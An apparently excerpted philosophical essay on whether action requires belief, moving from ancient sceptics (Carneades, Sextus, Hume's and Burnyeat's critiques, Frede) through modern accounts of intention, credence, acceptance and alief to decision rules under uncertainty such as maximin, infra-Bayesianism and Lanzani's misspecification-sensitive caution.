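Carneades wrote nothing, and ancient readers already disagreed about which premise he was denying. According to his pupil Clitomachus, whom Cicero reports, he distinguished taking an impression to be true from merely following it, and held that people can act and answer questions by following impressions. On this reading, he denied the second premise, because the kind of assent that action requires is weaker than belief. Philo of Larissa, a later head of the Academy, thought that Carneades allowed a wise person to have opinions while recognising that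 they might be wrong. In that case he gave up the third premise, since his wise person does have beliefs.

Carneades answers the charge about rational agency better than Arcesilaus does, because the woman who tries the handle is responding to evidence. She relies on the door more once it has passed the test, and she gives up on it if the handle turns out to be painted on. But this also makes it harder to say what a believer has that she lacks. Aenesidemus, who founded or revived Pyrrhonism in the first century BCE, seems to have had this worry. Burnyeat argues that Aenesidemus turned to Pyrrho partly because he thought the Academy had let belief back in by relying on what is persuasive.

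### Sextus Empiricus

Sextus says that the Pyrrhonist lives by appearances, which include both the evidence of the senses and arguments that appear sound. An ordinary life, as he describes it, has four parts. People can perceive and think by nature. They act on feelings they can't help, as when they eat because they are hungry. They adopt the laws and customs of their society, and they learn skills from others, as Sextus learned medicine.

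The woman can leave the room with these resources. She sees the door, thirst drives her towards the well outside, and by custom people leave through doors, not windows. If the latch is unusual, someone has taught her how it works. She can also respond to things she doesn't see. Sextus allows what he calls commemorative signs, where one thing reminds a person of another that has regularly accompanied it. Smoke under the door would remind her of fire, and she would use the window.

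Sextus does speak of assent, but it is passive. A Pyrrhonist who feels hot would not say "I think I am not heated". The Pyrrhonist also grants that honey appears sweet but suspends judgment about whether it really is. Which premise Sextus rejects depends on whether this kind of assent is a belief, which modern scholars dispute.

Sextus also argues that suspending judgment makes life better. He compares the Pyrrhonist to the painter Apelles, who was trying to paint the foam on a horse's mouth. Apelles gave up and threw his sponge at the picture, and the mark it left looked like foam. In the same way, people who seek the truth to gain peace of mind give up and find that they are calm. They still suffer from hunger and cold, but they don't add to their suffering by believing that hunger is bad by nature. Faced with the tyrant, Pyrrhonists will perhaps follow the laws and customs they grew up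 with, and will bear it more easily than someone with firm opinions.

That last answer shows that a Pyrrhonist can choose, but it gives less assurance that they would live well. A Pyrrhonist from a society whose customs permit the unspeakable act could carry it out just as calmly. Burnyeat thinks a Pyrrhonist loses a great deal in any case. He compares the life that remains to an empty shell of the person's former life, because beliefs about what is good give a life much of its point as well as its troubles.

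### Hume's version

David Hume made the charge famous again in 1748, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. If everyone steadily followed Pyrrhonian principles, he wrote, all conversation and action would stop, and people would remain in "a total lethargy" until they starved. But he thought there was no danger of this, because "nature is always too strong for principle". The first trivial event in daily life would dispel the Pyrrhonist's doubts, and the Pyrrhonist would join others in laughing at himself.

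The Stoics argued that a person without beliefs could not act. Hume agreed, and added the psychological claim that nobody could remain without beliefs, however good the sceptical arguments were. He inferred that many of our beliefs don't rest on reasons, since they survive when the reasons fail, and he attributed them to habit and imagination.

Hume is closer to Sextus here than his mockery suggests. They agree that nature makes people respond to things in ways they can't justify. Hume calls this response a belief, while Sextus calls it assent to an appearance and says he can give it without holding any beliefs. Watching someone walk to a door would not show which description is correct.

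### Burnyeat's objection

Burnyeat notes that Hume assumed a life without belief is impossible, even though Sextus had described one in some detail. Burnyeat argues that Sextus applies the word "true" only to claims about how things really are, so a report of how something appears is neither true nor false. To believe something is to accept it as true, and a person who suspends judgment about reality and follows appearances has therefore given up every belief, even the belief that it is day. When the woman assents to the appearance of a door, she is only acknowledging what is happening to her.

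Burnyeat's main objection concerns the thought that keeps a sceptic suspending judgment, which is that every claim seems to have an opposing claim that deserves belief just as much. A sceptic reaches this thought by working through many arguments, and Burnyeat says that accepting a conclusion on the strength of an argument is hard to distinguish from believing it for that reason. Someone can find that honey tastes sweet and still withhold the judgment that it is sweet, but when a conclusion strikes them as correct because they have followed the argument for it, there seems to be no further judgment to withhold.

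Burnyeat also argues that someone who feels pulled in two directions and can't decide is more likely to be anxious than calm. The sceptic's calm seems to come from being satisfied that the two sides are equal, which is hard to distinguish from believing that they are. So Burnyeat's sceptic can leave the room, but can't reason their way to suspending judgment without forming a belief about how the reasoning came out.

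Hauptli (2005) offers the sceptic two replies. The sceptic could admit to a few beliefs about arguments and claim only to have none about the world. This gives up the claim to live without belief but keeps most of the position. The other reply, which Hauptli prefers, is that the sceptic doesn't argue for anything. Sextus says that he records how things appear to him "like a chronicler". Someone who reads his record of opposing arguments may end up suspending judgment, much as people can take a moral from a story that doesn't prove it.

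The second reply has some merit, because a person can find an argument compelling without believing its conclusion. Many people have followed Zeno's argument that Achilles can never catch the tortoise, failed to find the mistake, and gone on believing that fast runners overtake slow ones. But they resist Zeno's conclusion because they have a belief that contradicts it, whereas sceptics have no belief that would make them resist the conclusion that all arguments balance. Sceptics also act on that conclusion by withholding judgment on the next question, which is at least very close to believing it.

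### Frede's sceptic with beliefs

Frede rejects the third premise. He thinks Pyrrhonists had many beliefs and gave up only those of a certain kind. His main evidence is a passage where Sextus distinguishes two senses of the Greek word *dogma*. In the wide sense, it means going along with something, and the sceptic does go along with how things appear. In the narrow sense, it means assenting to one of the non-evident things that the sciences investigate, and the sceptic never does that.

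If someone comes in from outside and we ask whether it is still raining, they will say yes or no without hesitation. Frede sees no reason to think a sceptic would answer differently, or mean anything different by the answer. If the answer is yes, we would normally say the person believes it is raining. Sceptics do not also claim to have grasped, by reason, the true nature of things.

He supports the distinction with an example about wine. Suppose a wine tastes sweet to someone, and a friend explains that it tastes that way only because the drinker has just eaten something sour. A drinker who accepts this explanation stops thinking the wine is sweet. Now suppose the friend says instead that there is no such thing as sweetness in reality, only chemicals that taste a certain way. The drinker might accept this too and still think the wine is sweet. So a person can have an ordinary belief about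 the wine without having any view about its true nature. By the same reasoning, the woman believes there is a door in front of her, as anyone would.

*The Beliefs of a Pyrrhonist* (Barnes 1982) called the sceptic who has no beliefs "rustic" and Frede's sceptic "urbane". The urbane reading has serious difficulties as an interpretation of Sextus. Burnyeat objects that ordinary beliefs cause much of the anxiety that Sextus promises to cure. People worry about money because they believe it is good to have, and they don't need a philosophical theory to believe this. Frede can partly accommodate this objection, because he agrees that ordinary people tend to be dogmatic about what is good and bad. But Burnyeat also notes that Sextus's attack on tests of truth extends to "it is day", his opponents' stock example of something evident.

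Frede says that a belief is dogmatic because of the person's attitude to it, whatever the belief is about. De Sá Pereira doubts that anyone could make this distinction in a principled way. Most people have to calculate that 2,346 times 7 is 16,422, but a mathematical savant might see it at once. If sceptics may believe only what strikes them without reasoning, a sceptic who is a savant may believe this but not most other sceptics.

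On Frede's reading of Sextus, the Pyrrhonists escape the charge of inaction because they have ordinary beliefs, so they are not an example of people who act without any. Someone who wants to use them as such an example has to take the rustic reading and face Burnyeat's objection.

### Grgić's refusal of the question

Grgić argues that Sextus would refuse to say whether he had beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is and whether action requires one, so the question concerns something non-evident, and a Pyrrhonist suspends judgment about it. For example, a woman can say that she was thirsty and went out to the well, and only someone with a theory of action will insist on adding that she believed the door was there.

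This reading also changes the role of appearances, which many scholars take to be the Pyrrhonist's guide to action. Grgić points out that appearances can't settle every choice. For example, a hungry Pyrrhonist might see a sandwich on a day when the law forbids eating, and both the hunger and the law belong to ordinary life. Assenting to an appearance also isn't enough to produce action, because someone can agree that it feels hot and stay where they are. In Grgić's view, "attending to" appearances means only that Pyrrhonists can't reject them, and the four parts of ordinary life list things people do but don't provide a method for choosing between them.

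This explains why Sextus is so dismissive of the charge, and it lets him avoid contradicting himself. But it doesn't show whether the charge is correct, because a person who declines to say whether she has beliefs still either has them or doesn't.

### Which sense of "belief" the argument needs

"Belief" has a strict, a loose and an ordinary sense in this debate. In the strict sense, which Frede thinks Sextus had in mind, a belief is a view that its holder claims to base on insight into the true nature of things. Nobody needs such a belief to leave a room, so the argument fails in this sense. In the loose sense, as Grgić notes, to believe something is just to be disposed to act in a certain way. A woman who heads for the door when she wants to leave therefore believes that the door is the way out. The argument succeeds in this sense, but only because the definition guarantees it. An observer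 could attribute as-if beliefs to her on the same grounds. Frede doubts that the difference between acting because one believes something and acting as if one did would matter to a sceptic, since it has no practical consequences.

In the ordinary sense, to believe something is to take it to be true, and in that sense the debate is about more than words. De Sá Pereira reports that Striker (2001), in *Scepticism as a Kind of Philosophy*, thinks the Stoics and Arcesilaus meant different things by "assent". Even so, we can ask what the woman could do if she had impressions, impulses and habits but took nothing to be true. She could walk through the door. Arcesilaus's argument seems right about that, and the crudest version of the charge is mistaken.

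Planning is harder to explain without beliefs. Suppose it appears to her that the market closes at six, and that if it closes at six, she has to leave now. If she took both to be true, she could conclude that she has to leave now. But she has only the two appearances, and all that could follow from them is a third appearance, that she has to leave now, which may or may not occur to her. If she reasons her way to it by relying on the first two, she is treating them much as a believer would. A principle such as "do whatever appears likely to get you what you want" would not help, because she would have to rely on that too.

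Sextus could reply that nature has given even a person without beliefs the ability to think, and that one appearance calls up another, as seeing smoke makes her think of fire. This is plausible for familiar sequences, but less so for a new plan with several steps, such as collecting a debt from a neighbour who is only home until five and then getting to the market by an unfamiliar route. To make such a plan, she needs something to use as a premise, and philosophers still disagree about whether anything weaker than a belief would do. A person who lived entirely by appearances could therefore probably act, but her life would be less like other people's than Sextus suggests.

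## What an intentional action needs, if it does not need full belief

Modern philosophers studying intentional action have looked for weaker substitutes for belief, and most of them start from Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which collects papers he published from 1963 on. According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason wants to do something of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. For example, a cook might add sage to a stew because they want to improve its taste and believe that adding sage will do so. The want can be anything from a sense of duty to a passing whim.

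The want and the belief also have to cause the action. A cook might have both and still add the sage only because someone jogged their hand. Even when the want and the belief do cause the action, it may not be intentional if they cause it in an unusual way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention describes someone who intends to signal an accomplice by shaking. The intention makes them so nervous that they shake, but they don't shake intentionally. Davidson therefore required the want and the belief to cause the action "in the right way", though he later gave up hope of defining that phrase without circularity.

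### Four beliefs that action might require

A belief that the action is of the right kind can be more or less demanding. The agent might need to believe any of these:

- The act is possible.
- They are doing it.
- It will work.
- It has a better chance of working than doing nothing has.

Davidson describes a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He has no confidence that the tenth will come out. If all ten do, he made them intentionally, but at the time he didn't believe that he was making ten copies or that pressing hard would work.

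The example is also a problem for one of Davidson's own formulations, which requires a belief that the action will, or probably will, be of the desired kind, because the man may think that success is unlikely. Another example is a guest in a rented flat who hears an alarm and finds a panel of twenty unmarked buttons. She assumes that exactly one of them stops the alarm, and presses one at random, thinking it probably won't work. If it does, we might hesitate to say that she stopped the alarm intentionally, because she was lucky. But she certainly pressed the button intentionally, and she did it to stop the alarm. Davidson's account can cover her if she wants to do something that *might* stop the alarm, since she then only has to believe that pressing the button might stop it.

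People can even pursue two goals when they know they can't achieve both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that this is sometimes rational. For example, a buyer might bid for two flats, knowing that the first sale to go through will cancel the other bid. If bidding required her to believe that the bid would succeed, she would have to believe that both bids would succeed, which she knows is impossible.

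An agent does not have to believe that the act is possible, either. Davidson holds that nobody can intend to do what they believe to be impossible, but this does not rule out intending an act without having an opinion about whether it is possible. Someone recovering from paralysis may not know whether they can clench their fist yet. If they try with the hand anaesthetised and behind their back, and the fist closes, they seem to have clenched it intentionally without believing that they were doing it, or that they could.

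That leaves the belief that the act has a better chance than doing nothing. The man with the carbon paper, the guest, the buyer and the patient all seem to have it. Acts of pure emotion are harder to fit in. A driver who kicks a car that won't start doesn't think the kick will help. Speaks (2004), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, lists such actions, which Rosalind Hursthouse called "arational", among the problems for Davidson. Davidson could answer that the driver wants to kick the car and believes that swinging a foot at it is a way of doing so, but then the condition requires very little.

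### Whether intending to do something includes believing that one will

Despite these cases, Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that to intend to do something just is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. This would explain why it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not."

Defenders of a belief requirement have several replies to the carbon copier. One is that he intends only to try to make ten copies. But if he tries and makes nine, he hasn't done what he intended. Another is that someone can be doing a thing without ever completing it, as a pedestrian can be crossing a road when a bus stops them halfway. The man could then know that he is making ten copies even if he isn't sure every stroke has gone through. This second reply works well if he can go over the faint letters again, but less well if he has only one attempt.

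*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) quotes a weaker condition proposed by Kieran Setiya. It requires that a person who does something intentionally either believes that they are doing it, is more confident of this than they would otherwise be, or does it by doing other things that meet the condition. The man meets it because he believes he is pressing hard, and the patient meets it if trying makes them more confident that the fist is closing. This condition is much more plausible, but it does not require either of them to believe that they will succeed.

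Davidson's main argument against identifying an intention with a belief is that they rest on different reasons. A sailor intends to reef the mainsail because a squall is coming and reefing will stop the boat from capsizing. These are reasons to reef the sail, but they aren't in themselves evidence that the sailor will do it. A forgetful person can have every reason to post their bills on the way to work, and intend to, while their record gives them good reason to doubt that they will. *Why Cognitivism?* reviews the standard arguments that intending entails believing and finds none of them compelling. The oddness of "I intend to, but I might not" is weak evidence for that entailment, since a man who expects the police to question him on Tuesday can sincerely say that he intends to go to a concert that night but may be in jail.

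### Credence

If the guest with the alarm doesn't believe that her button will work, a credence might explain her choice instead. With twenty buttons and exactly one that works, her credence that she has found it is 0.05. Suppose that stopping the alarm is worth 100 to her, and that another button calls the fire brigade, which is worth −60. Pressing a button at random then has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 0.05 × 60 = 2, so she should press. If calling the fire brigade were worth −200, the expected value would be −5 and she should not press. She can make either choice without believing that the button will do anything.

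A high credence isn't the same as a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes someone with a ticket in a fair lottery whose credence that it will lose is 0.9999. She may still regard the matter as open, and so not believe that the ticket will lose. Yet she may believe that her son is at school, even though her credence in that is lower.

People can therefore act on credences without full belief, but they still need some opinions. The guest arrived at 0.05 by assuming that exactly one button works. She could give that assumption a credence too, but someone who had suspended judgment about everything would have no more reason to choose 0.05 than 0.5. And if we assign her the number only because it fits what she does, it is an as-if belief, which may not be what caused her to press the button.

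### Acceptance

A homeowner with 65,000 in savings is planning an extension. Her builders' estimates run from 40,000 to 60,000, and she expects to pay about 50,000. She plans as if it will cost 60,000, so she decides not to spend 10,000 on a new bathroom as well. But she doesn't believe it will cost that much. Offered an even bet that the bill would exceed 55,000, she would bet against it.

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), Bratman calls this attitude acceptance. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. The homeowner isn't pretending, and she is doing more than supposing something for the sake of argument, because she commits her savings on the basis of what she accepts. Someone may also believe a claim without accepting it, as when they believe that a ladder is stable but decline to take this for granted until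 they have checked it.

L. Jonathan Cohen drew a related distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) between belief, which he saw as an involuntary feeling that comes in degrees, and acceptance, which he saw as a policy a person chooses. A juror who has read about a confession that the judge excluded may be unable to stop believing that the defendant is guilty, but can refuse to use the confession as a premise and vote to acquit. Cohen also thought that accepting premises commits people to what follows from them, which belief doesn't guarantee. The woman who lived by appearances lacked this commitment. She could gain it by accepting her two premises about the market's closing time, and could then reason from them without believing either.

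It is hard to explain why the homeowner accepts these premises and not others. She uses 60,000 for her budget because she thinks running out of money halfway would be much worse than having some left over. That looks like a belief about when to accept a high estimate. If she merely accepts it too, we can ask why she accepts it, and so on. Something stable must also explain why she plans around one figure and bets on another, and her credences could do so. Suppose she could pay at most 55,000 for the extension if she also bought the bathroom, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the bill will be higher. If having both would leave her 4,000 better off and a half-built extension would leave her 30,000 worse off, doing both has an expected value of 0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 30,000 = −2,800. Planning on 60,000 may be a convenient way to decide against the bathroom without doing this calculation.

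The regress could end in a habit instead. An apprentice who always plans from the highest estimate because their employer does need not have any view about why this is wise. So the objection shows that acceptance can't be the only attitude behind an action, and Bratman can agree with that, since he wants room for both belief and acceptance. The objection doesn't show that people believe whatever they accept, or even that every acceptance rests on a belief.

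### Alief, habit and skill

Visitors to a high glass walkway often tremble, even though they believe the glass will hold them. In 2008, Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" for the automatic response that makes them tremble, which doesn't depend on what they think is true. If aliefs can affect people's behavior without their agreement, perhaps they can also produce the actions we usually explain by belief.

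An alief can explain why a visitor steps back from the edge, but not why another visitor, trembling just as much, walks across to meet a friend. Crossing to meet someone takes some grasp of where they are and how to reach them. A person with only aliefs would, like the Stoics' dog, move without acting for reasons.

Aliefs are also hard to separate from beliefs. Gendler's main test is that beliefs change in response to evidence and aliefs don't. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, replies that habits often do respond to evidence. People who start parking in a new place soon set off in the right direction when they leave the office, sometimes without thinking about it. Conversely, as Helton points out, there is evidence that people form many beliefs on poor grounds and keep them despite excellent evidence against them.

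Skill is a better candidate for guiding action intelligently. A good cyclist adjusts to every bend, and it seems far-fetched to say the cyclist has a separate belief about each adjustment. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and on his view the cyclist has the first kind of knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, among others, have argued that knowing how is a form of knowing that. If they are right, explaining action by skill probably still involves belief.

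Even if Ryle is right, skill mostly determines how to do something, not whether to do it. Schwitzgebel describes a driver, Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but drives towards it as usual the next two mornings. Ben may drive faultlessly, but he can't learn from his driving skill that the route no longer leads to work.

### Belief as a pattern of acting and reacting

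It is hard to say whether Ben believes that the bridge is closed. He understood the email and would answer correctly if asked. But he leaves home at the usual time, takes the old road, and forgets that his new route would pass the dry cleaner's.

Schwitzgebel's answer depends on a dispositional account of belief, in which believing something means being disposed to act and react as someone who believes it typically would. Ryle's example is a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. The skater will say so and object if others deny it, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn people. No single disposition is essential. A skater who doesn't warn the others because it would be fun to watch them fall in still believes the ice is thin.

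The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard objections to dispositional accounts of belief. The first is that what people do also depends on their other beliefs and their desires, so someone who likes getting wet may leave the umbrella at home despite believing it will rain. The second is that some beliefs hardly show in behavior, such as a Muscovite's belief in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong. Schwitzgebel can answer both because he doesn't try to define belief without mentioning other mental states, and because he counts private thoughts and feelings among the dispositions, so the Muscovite's silent disapproval is part of having the belief.

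If believing is having a cluster of dispositions, a person can have some of them and lack others. Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class. She is more surprised when they make good comments than when other students do, and these reactions affect her grading. Another character, Kaipeng, is convinced by the Stoics that death isn't bad, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he fears pain. Schwitzgebel calls these cases of in-between believing. It isn't quite right to say that Juliet believes all races are equally intelligent, or that she doesn't, just as it isn't quite right to call a computer that crashes only after printing reliable or unreliable.

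Schwitzgebel contrasts this view with several others. Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that people like Juliet believe what they sincerely judge, but this leaves out how she treats her students, which matters most to them. David Hunter holds that such people believe what their behaviour reflects, which leaves out what Juliet would say after thinking carefully. Darrell Rowbottom holds that they switch between beliefs as their circumstances change, but then it is unclear what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing the lawn. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that such conflicts force us to choose between belief's connection with speech and its connection with action, because only one can be part of what belief is. Schwitzgebel declines to choose. That seems reasonable as a description of Juliet, since anyone who knew all her dispositions would learn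 nothing more from being told whether she has the belief.

By contrast, Schwitzgebel says that the trembling visitor on the glass walkway does believe the glass is safe. Apart from the trembling, the visitor acts and reasons like someone who believes it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, dispute the account behind these verdicts, arguing that Schwitzgebel's changes to the older dispositional view don't succeed. His reason for using the word "belief" this way is partly practical. He thinks that if we count sincere judgement as belief, people will too easily conclude that they hold no racist beliefs.

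### Two readings of "action requires belief"

In *Is it Psychologically Possible for the Skeptic to Suspend All Belief?*, Schwitzgebel imagines a sceptic who will jump out of the path of a runaway carriage. On the dispositional account, being disposed to jump is part of believing that a carriage is coming, so the sceptic has at least part of that belief. This follows from how the account defines belief, just as a similar conclusion followed from the loose sense of "belief" in the ancient debate. Davidson's version of the claim that action requires belief may likewise follow from his account of belief, since he was, like Dennett, an interpretationist.

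The claim is only *nearly* true by definition, for two reasons. First, jumping is only one of many dispositions relevant to belief. A sceptic who jumps, but never consciously judges that a carriage is coming and would be less surprised than most people if it turned into a rooster, may be in between believing and not believing. Second, relying on a claim for one purpose isn't enough to count as believing it. The homeowner budgets as though the extension will cost 60,000, but she says it will probably cost less, bets that way, and won't be surprised when it does. She has too few of the relevant dispositions to count as believing the higher figure.

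In a comment on Schwitzgebel's article, a reader objected that his definition of belief is circular. Someone acting as though they had eaten a poisonous mushroom would be sluggish and confused, but someone who *believes* they have eaten one races to the hospital. So "acting as though it were so" seems to mean acting as though one believed it. Hunter's wording avoids the problem, at least in this case. He says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. Going to the hospital would serve the goals of someone who had eaten the mushroom and wanted to live.

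Schwitzgebel uses "judgement" for consciously and explicitly taking something to be true. If belief means judgement, "action requires belief" is a psychological claim that could be false, and it is false for many single actions. People walking don't judge that now is the moment to shift their weight. Schwitzgebel suggests that someone absorbed in a skilled activity might make no judgements at all, though he expects that a sceptic who tried to live this way would succeed only for moments at a time.

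Planning remains the harder case. The woman who wants to collect a debt before going to the market could accept that her neighbour is home until five and plan her route on that premise. If she arrives at half past four and finds the house dark and the door locked, she can drop the premise and go straight to the market. But it is hard to explain why she drops it without saying that she now takes her neighbour to be out.

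## Choosing a rule for situations one has not foreseen

A plan covers only the possibilities its maker has thought of. The woman collecting a debt knows what to do if her neighbour is out, but not if he has died and his heirs deny the loan. An agent who expects gaps like this could adopt a general rule in advance, such as "avoid the worst outcome", and apply it to any situation the plan doesn't cover. It is less clear that anyone can justify such a rule without some view of the situations in which it will be used.

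### Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion

The economist Frank Knight held that uncertainty is "radically distinct from the familiar notion of Risk". A roulette player faces risk, because anyone can calculate the chances. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* uses the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where people can imagine the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. Other writers extend the term to possibilities nobody has thought of.

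Maximin is the best-known rule for choosing without probabilities. It tells an agent to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The car buyer could lose 6,000 by buying and nothing by walking away, so maximin tells the buyer to walk away. The Hurwicz criterion, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also counts the best outcome. The agent picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and gives each option the value

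$$\alpha \times \text{best outcome} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{worst outcome}.$$

Buying is then worth 4,000α − 6,000(1 − α), which is above 0 only if α exceeds 0.6. To justify buying, the buyer's credence that the car is good must also exceed 0.6, but the two thresholds match only because the table has two columns. Suppose instead that there are two cars, each with ten possible histories. The first would be a good buy on nine of them and a lemon on one, while the second would be a good buy on one and a lemon on nine. Both rules rate the two cars equally, whatever α is.

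Now suppose the buyer's employer might move to a town that no bus serves. Without a car, the buyer would lose the job, which would cost 8,000. Even a lemon would get the buyer to work for long enough to find another job, at an extra cost of 1,000.

| | Good car | Lemon | Lemon, and employer moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | +4,000 | −6,000 | −7,000 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | −8,000 |

The worst outcome of walking away is now worse than the worst outcome of buying, so buying is the maximin choice. It is also the choice under the Hurwicz criterion for every value of α. Adding the employer's move reversed the advice, even though the facts about the car are unchanged and the move may be very unlikely. Expected utility is much less sensitive to an improbable addition. If the buyer starts at even odds and moves a thousandth of the total credence from "lemon" to the new column, the expected loss from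 buying rather than walking away falls from 1,000 to 993.

Wald's way of comparing rules also depends on which situations are listed, even though it rejects only rules that another rule dominates. Buying only the cars that fail inspection is a dominated rule if the inspector is honest. But it is the best of the four rules if the inspector usually fails good cars and passes lemons so that a friend can buy the good ones cheaply. Exp3's guarantee holds for any rewards within known limits, but it requires a fixed list of actions and many rounds.

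Even with a fixed list, the choice of rule depends on how common each kind of situation is. In Aryal and colleagues' experiment, the worst-case agent had much less regret than the ordinary agent in environments that almost always contained a trap, and more regret in those that almost never did. If we treat their median regrets as averages, the worst-case agent does better overall only if more than about 6% of environments are of the first kind. Someone can recommend it without knowing which environment comes next, but needs a reason to think such environments are at least that common.

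### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is meant to reduce how much an agent has to foresee. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that share some property. In her AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of zeros and ones. An agent might suspect that every even-numbered digit is zero and have no idea about the rest. Its hypothesis is then the set of all distributions in which the even-numbered digits are zero, whatever probabilities they give for the odd-numbered ones.

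An ordinary Bayesian could try to express the same ignorance by averaging over possible patterns in the odd digits. But the average is a definite prediction that the agent must be able to calculate. Kosoy describes such an agent as having a dogmatic belief that the world is computationally simple. The belief is false if, for example, a more powerful computer works out which digit the agent thinks is more likely and always produces the other one.

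To evaluate a policy π, the infra-Bayesian agent finds its lowest expected utility within each set $H_i$, and then averages these figures using a weight $w_i$ for each hypothesis:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i \min_{P\in H_i}\mathbb{E}_P[u\mid\pi]$$

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.8 to "the even digits are zero" and 0.2 to a hypothesis that allows anything. Someone offers it a bet that wins one euro if the next even digit is zero and loses one euro otherwise. The bet is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the agent accepts. Both hypotheses allow a similar bet on an odd digit to lose, so that bet is worth −1 under each and the agent refuses.

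An infra-Bayesian agent can deal with a world too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. It needs only a set of probability distributions that contains the true one. If its hypotheses are learnable, then in the long run it gets at least the reward that set guarantees. A set that allows anything always contains the true distribution, but it guarantees very little. The agent therefore needs to have thought of some useful property that the world really has.

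### The blackmailer and the termites

Kosoy's blackmail case shows how uninformative such a property can be. As before, the blackmailer writes only if the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Suppose that termites come in one month out of ten whatever the owner does, that they cost 10,000, and that the blackmailer asks for 1,000. An owner who always refuses then gets a letter only when there are termites, while one who always pays gets a letter only when there are none.

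| | Months with a letter | Loss in such a month | Average monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Always pay | 90% | 1,000 | 1,900 |

If one counts only the months with letters, paying seems to save 9,000. Over all months, it costs an extra 900, because willingness to pay brings most of the letters.

In one of Kosoy's two incomplete models, letters and payments have no effect on termites. If the probability of termites is 0.1 each month, refusing to pay loses 1,000 a month on average, however many letters come, while paying could lose 2,000 a month on average if a letter came every month. In the other model, paying prevents termites, and the worst case for both policies is that no letter comes and termites cause a loss of 10,000.

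With equal weights on the two models, refusing is worth −5,500 and paying is worth −6,000. The rival model lowers both figures equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. For the same reason, the hypothesis that a meteor will destroy everything whatever the agent does can't paralyse an infra-Bayesian agent. But the owner must have the first model among their hypotheses. An owner who had never considered that letters might have no effect on termites would not have this reason to refuse.

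To handle predictors such as the one in Newcomb's problem, the agent allows for any prediction but adds the assumption that a false one would lead to infinite utility. Experience never contradicts this assumption, because the predictor is never wrong. A false prediction also can't be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will be true. It then compares $1 million for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one. Kosoy later replaced the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which is a tidier way to represent something impossible.

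The device fails if nothing tests the prediction. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the agent would leave the first on seeing the second full. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both and leaves the second box empty. The agent never sees the second box full, so it can't prove the predictor wrong, and being willing to leave the first box gains it nothing.

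Kosoy changed her mind about a related case called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent willing to pay gains $499,950 on average. In the comments on Finnveden's article in 2019, Kosoy thought that incomplete models could not handle this case, because an agent can't observe what the predictor would have done if the coin had landed the other way. By the time of the interview, she included it among the problems that infra-Bayesianism solves. The coin lands heads half the time, and the agent's response then shows whether the prediction was right. But an agent that discards the tails case after seeing heads will refuse to pay, contrary to its earlier plan. To prevent this, Kosoy and her coauthor Alex Appel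 have the agent keep a record of what its policy would have earned if it had observed something else.

### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

In economics, a model is misspecified if the true process is not among the possibilities it allows. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent who suspects that its models are misspecified and adjusts its caution according to how well they explain what it has seen.

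His simplest example shows why some caution is needed. In each round, a player bets on heads, bets on tails or stays out. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and staying out earns 0. The player thinks the chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.4, but it is really 0.6. Because 0.4 fits the results better than 0.9, a Bayesian player becomes convinced of it, bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 a round on average. More evidence doesn't help, because the player never considers 0.6 as a possibility.

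Lanzani's agent doesn't fully trust any model q. It imagines an opponent who can replace q with another distribution p, but who has to pay more the further p is from q. The value of an action under q is

$$\min_{p}\left(\mathbb{E}_p[u]+\frac{1}{\lambda}R(p\,\|\,q)\right),$$

where R is relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from q. The agent averages these values over its models, weighted by its belief in each. If λ is close to 0, changing the model is very expensive and the agent nearly maximises expected utility. If λ is very large, the agent nearly follows maximin. Lanzani sets λ equal to the models' average failure to fit the data per round, divided by a constant c.

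In the coin example, this failure settles at about 0.081. The bet on tails looks worse than staying out once λ is above about 0.405, so the player stops betting if c is below 0.2. If the chance of heads really were 0.4, the failure would shrink to zero, and the player would bet on tails and earn 0.2 a round.

Lanzani shows that, for a suitable c, this rule comes as close as we like to meeting two standards in the long run. First, the agent earns at least what its safest action guarantees, even if all its models are wrong. Second, if one of its models is right, or nearly so, the agent does about as well as if it had known the truth. In some problems, a rule that reacts much more weakly to poor fit fails the first standard because the agent ends up trusting whichever wrong model fits best, and a rule that reacts much more strongly fails the second because the agent ends up following maximin.

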